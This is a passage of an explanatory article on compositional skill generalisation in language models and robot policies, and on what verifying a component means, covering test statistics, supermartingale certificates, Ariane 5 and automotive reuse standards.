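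Applying this limit to a separate atomic test means multiplying it by another coverage factor, the largest ratio between a context's share of the test and its share of first steps. If no kind of door is more than twice as common in the test as at the start of deliveries, the atomic error is at most 10%. The limit doesn't cover doors that the robot meets only halfway through a delivery, with a parcel in its gripper. The argument also assumes that any atomic mistake makes the whole task fail. If a robot pushes a door the wrong way, tries again and still delivers the parcel, its delivery record doesn't show the mistake.

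### Finding the right combination

The large number of possible chains makes recombination attractive, but it also makes a working chain harder to find. If only one of the million six-step chains works, a system that tries chains at random needs a million attempts on average. Checking progress after each step reduces this to at most 60, because there are ten skills to try at each of the six steps. The learner in Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem has this advantage because its demonstrations of a new task include every intermediate result. The methods for combining skills by logical rules avoid most of the search because a person states the combination or writes a specification from which software can plan.

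An ordinary request often doesn't say which skills to combine, and a language model may not notice that it needs to combine any. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of two simple word tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with some examples of both together. More examples of the simple tasks made most models worse at the combined task, because the models tended to do only one of the two. In their theoretical analysis, the simple examples can help if the model matches each one to the right step of the combined task, but can do harm if the model ignores that structure.

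Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, study when a learner can work out for itself both skills and routing, which determines where each intermediate result goes next. In solving two equations, a student might derive $x = 2y + 1$ from one equation and substitute it into the other. Substitution is the skill, and sending the expression to the other equation is the routing. Kong and colleagues prove that the distribution of worked solutions is enough to identify both under certain conditions, such as different choices leaving different visible traces. The learner can then handle a new combination if training included each local connection that the combination needs. The theory allows for incompatible parts, so it doesn't guarantee that every combination will work.

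If every training problem comes with one standard worked solution, a skill always appears with its usual routing, and a model can reproduce the solutions without learning that the two are separable. Reinforcement learning can help because the model produces varied attempts and training favours those that succeed. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts send an earlier result to the right place, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 20% of the others. Successful attempts then make up 24% of the total. A quarter of them contain the useful routing, compared with 10% of all attempts, so rewarding success makes that routing more common. If no attempt contains it, rewarding success cannot reinforce it.

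## How well trained models recombine skills

Well before language-model agents existed, researchers were testing whether neural networks could recombine what they had learned. In SCAN, a benchmark Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network has to turn short commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice and turn left" into JUMP JUMP LTURN. Networks did almost perfectly on new commands that resembled the training ones. But a network whose training data included "jump" only on its own nearly always failed on commands such as "jump twice". Networks also got most commands wrong when the correct sequence was longer than any in training.

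Later results on SCAN vary widely with the method used. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues scored at least 99% on every version of the test by prompting a language model to break each command into parts and translate them in turn. Models that learn by imitating correct answers still do badly on long sequences. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), Fu and Liu trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, and it got 11.9% of the long sequences right. Further training by reinforcement learning raised this to 18.5% with a reward for fully correct answers, and to 23.4% with partial credit for the right actions and the right structure.

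*Faith and Fate*, by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, extended the question to large language models in 2023, using problems such as long multiplication. As He and colleagues describe it, the study represented each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and found that accuracy can fall as the graph becomes more complex. Since then, much of the research has focused on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

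### Learning to combine string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a task that no model could have seen before, using 25 short string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_15 puts quotation marks around every character, so "abc" becomes "«a»«b»«c»", and func_16 removes repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab". Llama 3.1 8B had to work out a function's output without running any code.

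Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers showed the model each function's code, collected its correct answers, and trained it on those answers with the code removed from the prompt, so it had to remember what each function did. In the second, the model never saw the code and practised on some of the functions by reinforcement learning, with a reward only when the final string was right. The test used the remaining functions, which the model had learned individually but never practised combining.

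| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |

Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on a chain longer than two.

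Small errors adding up explain only part of the low scores in the first row. After practice on single functions, the model got about 90% of them right. If its errors were independent, it would get two in a row right 81% of the time, but it did so less than 25% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Without reinforcement learning on pairs, the model ignored the composition in more than half of its failures, for example by working out only one function, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than 35%. After practice on pairs, it no longer ignored the composition, and its most common error, at 55%, was a mistake inside a single function.

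This result bears on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. Critics argue that it only makes a model more likely to pick answers it could already produce. If so, a model without this training should catch up when it gets enough attempts. It did on problems with one or two functions, but on problems with five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. This is good evidence that the training gave the model an ability it had lacked, at least for practical purposes.

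The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Without further practice on Countdown, reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had not learned the Countdown basics failed completely. The transferred ability may be something general, such as carrying an intermediate result forward, because the string problems state which functions to combine, while Countdown players have to work out which operations to use. Transfer was still limited, and the best model solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles.

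### The shape of the combination

A chain of functions is the simplest way to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* uses Countdown to study more varied structures. It treats each arithmetic operation as a skill and sorts solutions by their pattern. For example, the solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 has the pattern A ÷ (B − C ÷ D).

The study trained models of three sizes by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved between 68% and 75% of puzzles with five numbers and between 41% and 45% of those with six. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and every four-number pattern built from it from training. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, first the three-number pattern and then the longer ones. It could already write such expressions before training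 but very rarely did so when they would solve the puzzle, so what it learned was when to use them.

Some four-number patterns were much harder than others. For each pattern shape, the table gives the share of the model's answers using that shape that were correct.

| Shape | Example | 1.5B, subtraction | 1.5B, division | 7B, subtraction | 7B, division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 92% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
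| Three on the left | (A + B × C) ÷ D | 81% | 77% | 84% | 83% |
| Three on the right | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 73% | 61% | 86% | 80% |

The columns show the last operation in the calculation, for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Balanced patterns were the easiest in every column because they need only two levels of calculation, whereas the others need three. The study attributes the difficulty of the last row to the order in which a language model writes. To produce 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), the model has to write "8 ÷" before the bracket, so it must plan ahead.

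The larger model's results don't support the study's strong claim that this need to look ahead is a fundamental barrier. The model, which has 7 billion weights, scored 3 points lower on patterns with three numbers on the right than on those with three on the left for division, but 2 points higher for subtraction. The advantage of balanced patterns held up better at this size. The number of skills in a plan is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. One three-step plan may be much harder than another if it requires a choice whose value depends on a later step.

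### Training on atomic tasks and on composed ones

He et al. directly compared training on atomic tasks with training on composed ones. Their tasks involve data structures, which organise information in a program. In an atomic task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to return only the final list, and a mistake at any step usually makes that list wrong.

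Copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning on one kind of task or the other, for the same number of steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30. There were three levels of difficulty.

At the first level, the model repeats a single skill, insertion, in five kinds of data structure. Training on atomic tasks improved performance on those tasks but gave only marginal gains on composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved performance on both. With either kind of training, accuracy still fell much faster with length on composed tasks than on atomic ones.

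The second level mixes insertions and deletions. Here atomic training gave little or no gain on composed tasks, and the model stayed close to its untrained performance as the number of switches between the two skills increased. The model with composed training did about as well on atomic tasks as the model trained only on atomic tasks. Two models from other developers showed the same pattern.

At the third level, the model builds a tree of summaries for a list of numbers. Each summary includes the total of one stretch of the list and combines the summaries of two shorter stretches. The model has to finish separate branches, then find and merge their results. All versions of the model were almost perfect at the atomic tasks. On composed tasks, the accuracy of the model trained on atomic tasks soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Training on composed tasks helped substantially, but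 accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

The comparison has a weakness at the first two levels. A composed problem contains several operations, so a model that trains on composed problems for the same number of steps gets more practice at each skill. The extra practice can't explain the result at the third level, where the models had almost nothing left to learn about the atomic tasks.

These results agree with those of Yuan and colleagues, although one study is known for a success and the other emphasizes a failure. In both, reinforcement learning on single skills did little to improve performance on combinations, while reinforcement learning on combinations improved performance on longer ones. The string experiment also suggests a cause of failure that the coverage bound leaves out. The model trained on single functions mostly failed because it mishandled the request as a whole, so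 it often never got as far as applying the second function to an unfamiliar input.

Kong and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Reinforcement learning on single skills raised a model's score from 4.8 to 14.8, and reinforcement learning on chains of skills raised it to 42.6. In another experiment, the model trained only on chains of three, yet its accuracy on single skills still rose by 43.7% compared with a model that had only imitated worked solutions. On new combinations of two to eight skills, the average gain was 40.3%.

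He et al. also ran their comparison on a tool-use benchmark, where an atomic task needs one function call and a composed task needs several. Training on atomic tasks again transferred poorly to composed ones. This is limited evidence about composition, because the benchmark's composed tasks require only parallel calls, none of which needs another's result. Looking up a customer's address and then booking a courier to it is harder, because the second call depends on the first.

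Composed training did not supply skills that the model lacked. Performance improved only modestly when the new tasks required calculations in several dimensions, or required the model to recognise a data-structure problem in a story about clinic appointments.

### What the model needs beforehand

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has never seen examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems. In each problem, the model must find a function's output or the input that produces a stated output, and the answer feeds into the next problem. The model first learned from worked solutions. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems then brought large improvements if those solutions had included chains of two, but none if they had included only single problems, even though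 the model had all the separate skills.

The paper notes that this is hard to reconcile with the string experiment, where the first stage contained no combinations. A likely reason is that the two models began reinforcement learning with different chances of success. The string model practised on pairs of functions and could already solve some problems with several functions, including about 5% of those with three. The algebra model started on chains of at least three, and if it almost never completed one, training had almost no successes to reinforce. If so, it would help to start with the shortest combinations and lengthen them gradually, or to show the model a few worked examples first.

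*TimeThink* (2026), which uses questions about data that change over time, is more optimistic. Reinforcement learning raised the score on one type of composed question by 0.18, but raised scores on the single skills involved by only 0.10. The paper argues that the model must have learned how to combine the skills, because better single skills can't raise the composed score by more than their own gain. But they can. If two skills each improve from 80% to 90% and both must succeed, the chance that both do rises from 64% to 81%, a gain of 17 points. A better argument is that another type of composed question gained only 0.04 from almost the same improvement in single skills, so something other than the single skills must explain the difference.

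The results on imitation also vary. In the string experiment, imitation failed even on pairs. The model imitated its own successful attempts, and it started with few good ones. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a program instead wrote correct worked solutions for the model to imitate. The model then did well on composed tasks of the size it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. Imitation can therefore teach a model to combine skills if the examples are good. But in both experiments, as on SCAN's long sequences, it generalized poorly beyond the examples.

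### A robot and an air fryer

Robots are a harder test because they can't start every skill from a tidy state. In April 2026, the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a model with about 5 billion weights that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its skills are spread through one network rather than divided into separate routines. The network was trained on data from many robots, videos of people, and material from the web. It can also take as input a picture of the desired next state, which a second model generates.

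*π0.7*, a technical report by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes several short tasks for which they had collected no robot data. The robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan. The longer new tasks were putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel.

The air fryer task shows that a robot can have the skills it needs but fail to combine them correctly on its own. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026), when told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot made a few false starts, then did part of the task but didn't finish. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used records of the coaching to train a higher-level policy that issues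 the instructions itself. Across five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as with a live coach.

A person coaching the robot chooses which skill comes next and can respond to what has just happened. A coached success therefore shows that the robot can carry out familiar skills in a new setting, but not that it could have planned the task. Once the policy has trained on the coaching, the task is no longer entirely new to the system, even though nobody has demonstrated the movements.

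The report gives success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them, while familiar tasks often exceed 90%. The 60% to 80% range doesn't separate coached from uncoached attempts. Many of the individual results also include partial credit for progress. For example, loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so a robot that always did the first three steps but never closed the fryer would score 75% without completing the task.

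It is also hard to say how new the air fryer was to the model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in its own data in which a robot closes an air fryer, along with some material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company describes these as quite different from what its robot did, but The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. Ai and colleagues admit they can't be sure which tasks are truly new given such a large dataset, and reply that remixing familiar behaviour is what compositional generalisation means. That is a fair description of the goal, but replacing a bottle with a potato requires much less recombination than assembling the whole sequence from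 separate experiences of drawers, vegetables and other appliances.

Another of their tests is more convincing. The company had collected data of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. The researchers asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge, with familiar doors and a familiar plate. The robot did significantly better than the company's earlier models, although the generated pictures were critical to its success.

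Another experiment supports the view that varied training data make recombination possible. The researchers trained one version of the model without the most varied 20% of their data and another without a random 20%. The version without the most varied data did much worse on new short tasks, even though both had the same amount of data.

π0.7 transferred its shirt-folding skill to a different body, a large two-armed industrial robot for which there was no folding data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded a shirt with that robot, succeeded in 80.6% of 30 trials. The robot's grip differed from the one in the training data and suited its longer arms. This is impressive adaptation, but the sequence of folds was not new.

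### Theorem provers and stronger models

Formal mathematics makes it easy to check whether a combination works. *Ineq-Comp*, a benchmark that Zhao, Geng and colleagues published in 2025, starts with inequalities that AI provers can handle and combines or rewrites them in ways that people find easy. For example, anyone who can prove that $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$ can use the same proof twice to show that

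$$a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \ge 2ab + 2cd.$$

Most of the provers did poorly on such variants even when the prompt contained formal proofs of the parts, so not knowing the parts can't have been the whole problem. The shape of a proof matters too. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* reports that a prover trained by reinforcement learning favoured proofs with balanced subtasks and avoided those with most of the work on the right, much as the Countdown models did.

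These provers are from 2025, and the models in the string, Countdown and data-structure experiments have at most 8 billion weights, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. The large Lean libraries that AI systems have since written are better evidence, because a system that couldn't combine results would not have produced lemmas that later proofs use so often. But nobody withheld particular combinations from those systems during training, so the libraries don't measure how well the systems handle combinations they haven't seen.

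### What is settled and what depends on the test

Evidence now consistently shows that small language models do not learn to combine skills from practice on atomic tasks alone. *OMEGA* (2025) found this in mathematics too. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one of those skills, but in almost all cases they failed when a solution needed two together. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of composed problems in training. Practice on short combinations can help with longer and unfamiliar ones, though accuracy falls as the combinations grow. How much it helps depends partly on details of the test that are easy to overlook.

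One such detail is whether a problem requires every skill it includes. The string task includes the combination func_16(func_15(x)), which adds quotation marks around each letter and then removes repeats. The marks leave no two neighbouring characters the same, so the second function changes nothing, and a model that ignores it still gets the right answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task with 21 functions, after removing those that duplicate another or leave most inputs unchanged. It also keeps all orderings of the same functions together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model might train on one ordering and be tested on another, which is a smaller step from training than a new selection of functions.

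Average scores can also hide how a model does on hard cases. Countdown puzzles are usually generated by picking numbers and operations at random and keeping those with a whole-number result from 1 to 99. There are 120 ways to produce a puzzle with the pattern A + B + C + D but only one for A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), and the limit on results removes most multiplications and divisions. A model can therefore get a high average by being good at addition. To avoid this, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* chose the pattern first and found numbers to fit it, so that each pattern occurred about equally often.

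The measured benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning mainly improved a model's first answer, and that a model trained only by imitation did about as well when both had many attempts. In the string experiment, by contrast, extra attempts widened the gap on hard problems. The results are compatible if reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable on some problems and adds new abilities on others, depending on what the model could do before.

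For someone relying on a model, dependability may matter more than whether an ability is new. The Countdown models soon produced most five-number patterns at least once. They took much longer to get at least 80% of their answers with a given pattern right, and for some patterns they never did.

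## What it means for a component to be verified

A success rate such as 80% is of little use to someone who doesn't know the conditions under which it holds. A contract sets out those conditions. It consists of assumptions, which describe the component's inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee, which describes what the component does if the assumptions hold. For the delivery robot's door skill, a contract might look like this:

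| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about the start | The door is hinged, closed and unlocked, and opens away from the robot. The robot stands 50 to 100 centimetres from it, with an empty gripper and a clear camera view. |
| Assumptions about the whole run | The floor is dry, the door needs a push of at most 40 newtons, and nobody pushes back from the other side. |
| Guarantee | With a probability of at least 99%, the door is open by 80 degrees or more within 30 seconds, and the arm has never pressed on anything with more than 60 newtons. |

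The assumptions about the start are the skill's entry condition, and a program can check most of them before it calls the skill. No program can check in advance whether somebody will push back, so an engineer has to judge that from how people use the building. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) applies the same idea to ordinary software, where a routine's precondition is what its input must satisfy and its postcondition is what the routine then delivers.

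A contract is an if-then statement, such as "if the door is closed and unlocked when the skill starts, it will be open when the skill ends." If the door is locked, the skill can fail without breaking the contract. A weak contract is easy to meet. If this one required the door to be open at the start, a robot that never moved would meet it. Users therefore learn very little from the word "verified" until they have read the contract and know what kind of evidence supports the claim that the skill meets it.

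### What a pass rate shows

Developers often call a component verified when it has passed tests. NVIDIA publishes more than 300 "verified" skills for language-model agents and explains the label in *Evaluating AI Agent Skill Performance with NVIDIA SkillEvaluator* (2026). Software first scans each skill for problems such as leaked passwords, then looks for overlap with other skills. Finally, agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill. The skills raised the average score for correct answers from 46 to 87 out of 100.

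This is good evidence that the skills help on those tasks, but weaker evidence about how often any one skill will work. NVIDIA notes that the scores are not probabilities of passing, and it gives no confidence intervals. For 85% of the skills, the agent attempted each task only once, so a skill that always succeeds on half of the tasks looks the same as one that succeeds half of the time on every task. A developer could make the first skill dependable by narrowing its assumptions to the tasks it can do, but that would not help the second.

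A pass rate describes past runs. To infer anything about future runs, a tester also needs to know how many runs there were and how they were chosen. Skill-V, which scores stored runs against written rubrics, has the same limitation.

### The 3/n rule

A statistical bound turns a test record into a claim about future runs. Suppose a tester picks starting states at random from some collection, and the skill fails from a randomly picked start with an unknown probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is

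$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

If a skill's failure rate $p$ were greater than $3/n$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure would be less than $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. After $n$ clean runs, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $3/n$. For example, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of 1%, which is what the door contract requires. The 95% means that a skill with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so it describes the method and not this particular skill.

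Under this rule, high reliability takes a long time to test. To support a success rate of 99.9999%, a tester needs three million runs without a failure. At 13 seconds per door, that would take about 15 months of continuous testing.

The rule also fails if a developer tests several versions of a skill and keeps whichever ones pass. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. A library built this way will contain some skills that passed by luck. If a developer repairs a skill after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

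The limit holds for the average over the collection of starts, not for each start. If the robot stands at a sharp angle to the door in 0.5% of the collection, and the skill always fails from there, 300 runs have a 22% chance of including no such start. Even if the tester's 1% limit is correct, the skill will fail every time in a delivery where the previous skill always leaves the robot at that angle. The coverage factor introduced earlier, $C$, corrects for this. If no kind of start is more than $C$ times as common in use as in the tests, the limit for one call of the skill is $3C/n$. With a factor of 100, the tester needs 30,000 clean runs for a 1% limit.

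The independence of trials is also easy to overstate. The 105 trials in *Video2DoorTraversal* used only three doors, so they provide much less evidence about doors in general than trials on 105 different doors would.

Finally, a tester has to be able to tell whether a run has failed. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* that some failures show up only in an infinitely long run. If a contract requires the door to open eventually, a robot that is still trying after an hour hasn't broken it. The 30-second limit in the door contract avoids this problem.

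### Proving that a policy probably reaches its target

A proof can cover every permitted start, with no limit on how long a run lasts. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for policies that must reach a target without first entering a dangerous state. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function $V$ that gives every state a number. To prove that the policy succeeds with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is less than 1, $V$ must meet four conditions:

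1. $V$ is never negative.
2. $V$ is at most 1 at every permitted start.
3. $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ at every dangerous state.
4. Outside the target, wherever $V$ is below $1/(1-p)$, the average value of $V$ after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon > 0$.

$V$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with at most \$1, can't go into debt and plays a game that loses money on average. The gambler's average wealth never exceeds \$1, so the chance of ever holding \$100 is at most 1 in 100. Otherwise, that outcome alone would bring the average above \$1. In the same way, the robot's chance of reaching danger is at most $1-p$. The gambler also can't keep losing $\varepsilon$ on average forever without running out of money, so the game has to end. Likewise, the robot eventually reaches either the target or a state where $V$ is at least $1/(1-p)$.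 It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least $p$.

A robot moving along a corridor of squares illustrates the conditions. It must reach a door and avoid a staircase six squares from the door. It may start up to two squares from the door. Its wheels sometimes slip, so each move takes it one square closer to the door with 80% probability and one square further away with 20% probability. One function that satisfies the conditions is $V = 3^{d-2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the door.

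| Distance from the door | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Average $V$ after the next move | target | 0.29 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 23.4 | danger |

$V$ falls on average with each step the robot takes from any square between the door and the staircase, and it is 81 at the staircase. The robot therefore reaches the door safely with a probability of at least $1 - 1/81$, or 98.8%. An exact calculation from two squares away gives 99.6%, so the certificate's bound is correct but conservative. If the robot starts three squares away, where $V$ is 3, the bound drops to $1 - 3/81$, or 96.3%.

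In their 2023 paper, Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound from the same kind of function, using the fact that $V$ shrinks on average by some factor at each step and that danger is at least a certain number of steps away. In the corridor, $V$ falls on average to 87% of its current value with each move, and the robot needs at least four moves to reach the staircase. This limits the risk to $0.87^4/81$, which raises the bound on the probability of staying safe to 99.3%.

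### How far such proofs reach

In the corridor, a person can find $V$ by hand. For harder problems, Žikelić and colleagues use a neural network for $V$ and train it together with the policy. A second program checks the conditions on a grid of states and uses a limit on how quickly the functions can change to cover the states between grid points. When the check fails, the states that failed go back into training, and the cycle repeats. In 2022, the method certified probabilities of 90% to 93% on three simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and avoiding obstacles.

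Higher probabilities require a steeper function, and a steeper function needs a finer grid. For 99.9999%, $V$ has to climb from 1 at the start to a million at the danger. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead use the logarithm of $V$, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14. They also calculate tighter limits on how fast the networks' outputs can change. They certified 99.9999% on four tasks with two numbers in their state, in three minutes or less on average. On two tasks with three numbers, they reached at least 99.99% in under ten minutes. With four numbers, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

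A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so these methods are far from certifying a door skill that works from images. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to make certificates easier to find. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in suitable states. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the value of its policy can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. They prove that if the policy is certain to meet its specification, and some further conditions hold, the gap between this ceiling and the policy's value is a certificate of a related kind. An engineer could then evaluate the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning methods and check the result. So far, Abate and colleagues have tested this only on a small grid world.

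A policy may be safe even if the search for a certificate fails, since a suitable function might exist that the program didn't find. When the search succeeds, the 2022 and 2024 methods still depend on knowing how the system moves and how often random disturbances occur. If the corridor floor is wet and the wheels slip half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the robot reaches the staircase first in one run out of three. The proof's reasoning is then still correct, but its assumption about slipping is false.

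A verification tool can report no errors even when parts of a proof are missing. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) studies proofs about linked lists, in which each item points to its neighbours. It uses Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. Verus accepts a statement without proof if the author marks it as assumed. In one version that Claude wrote, the number of assumed statements fell from 75 to 11 as the work went on. Verus then reported 45 verified items and no errors, and a reader who saw only that report would not know that 11 statements still had no proof. All 11 concerned the link between the chain of items in memory and the abstract list it is supposed to represent, which is a central part of what it means for the program to be correct.

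### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number was too large, so the conversion caused an error and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

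The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that they were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Jézéquel and Meyer point out that the analysis was right for Ariane 4. Ariane 5, however, gains horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off, when it aligned the system. It continued into the flight only because Ariane 4 had needed a quick way to restart an interrupted countdown.

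As a contract, the software guaranteed correct operation on the assumption that the number stayed within its limit. Any evidence for that guarantee depended on the same assumption. Ariane 4's successful flights tested the software only on Ariane 4 trajectories, and a proof would also have had to assume such a trajectory. More flights or a more careful proof would not have made the unit any safer on Ariane 5.

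Testing the unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory could have exposed the problem, but the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody ran the test. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units, partly because engineers considered the units already fully qualified. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, it failed in the same way.

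Jézéquel and Meyer blame the lack of a written contract. The limit appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. They conclude that "reuse without a contract is sheer folly", and that stating the limit as a precondition in the code would probably have prevented the crash. The precondition could hardly have helped during the flight. They concede that engineers would probably have switched off such checks to save computing time. If the checks had stayed on, a violation would have caused an error, and the unit's specification required it to shut down after any error. The precondition would have had to help before the flight, by leading a reviewer to compare the limit with the new trajectory. This is a good reason to write preconditions down, but they help in this way only if somebody makes the comparison.

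### Components certified before their use is known

Car makers face this problem routinely, because suppliers design many parts before they know which car will use them. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier records its assumptions about how a car maker will use the part and shows that the part is safe if they hold. According to a training course from the chip maker NXP, engineers then have to validate these assumptions in the target system.

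Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the supplier has to record. Assumptions of use cover what the rest of the car must provide, such as response times and other safety mechanisms. Assumptions about the environment include electrical characteristics and communication protocols. A safety manual gives the car maker instructions for installing, configuring and testing the part.

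The standard describes other routes to reuse, including relying on a component's record in earlier products. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* considers only one of the four routes for software fully adequate, which is to develop the software specifically for reuse. Even then, adapting it to a new product means writing tests for the new requirements and assumptions.

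The US Federal Aviation Administration approves software only as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment. Its 2004 guidance on reusable software components lets a later project count evidence from an earlier project toward approval, but the developer has to state the component's functions, limitations and assumptions for whoever installs it.

A company that sold the door skill could do the same by stating in its manual that the gripper must be empty. An engineer who wants to use the skill for deliveries would see the conflict and either have the robot put the parcel on a shelf first or ask for new evidence that the skill works with a full gripper. This method catches only conflicts with assumptions that somebody thought to record. If all of the company's test robots had the same soft tyres, the company might never think to mention them. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended searching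 the flight software for such implicit assumptions.

### Skills with no fixed boundary

All of these methods require a component that an engineer can identify. A skill spread through the weights of a large network has no obvious boundaries, but researchers can look for its circuit, the parts of the network that contribute most to performing a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for different tasks in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and found 17 components that they all shared. Three were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. One attended mostly to the very start of the text, and the other two attended to words relevant to the task. The remaining 14 were MLP blocks, which process the information at each position.

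The paper suggests that such sharing may help a model generalise, because general-purpose parts can work in many new situations. But it warns that the components are coarse. Two tasks that use different features inside one block will appear to share the block, so the overlap may overstate how much the tasks have in common.

A developer can't safely treat a network's circuit for one task as a separate part. Suppose tests show that a network opens doors reliably, and the developer then trains it further to fold laundry. If the two skills share weights, the training may change how the network opens doors. An engineer can keep the old evidence for a stored program by confirming that its file is unchanged, but in a shared network the smallest thing they can check this way is the complete set of weights, which the laundry training has changed. The old results are still a reasonable guide to what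 to expect, but the developer has to test again before claiming that the new network meets the contract.

Model merging makes the problem worse. Developers merge models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them, which gives a new model without further training. Merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a robot's grip force in newtons is the product of two weights, and its contract allows at most 5 newtons. One model has the weights 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1, so both grip with 4 newtons and meet the contract. Averaging them gives a model with the weights 2.5 and 2.5, which grips with 6.25 newtons and exceeds the limit. Developers usually merge models that come from the same base and have more similar weights, which makes such a jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

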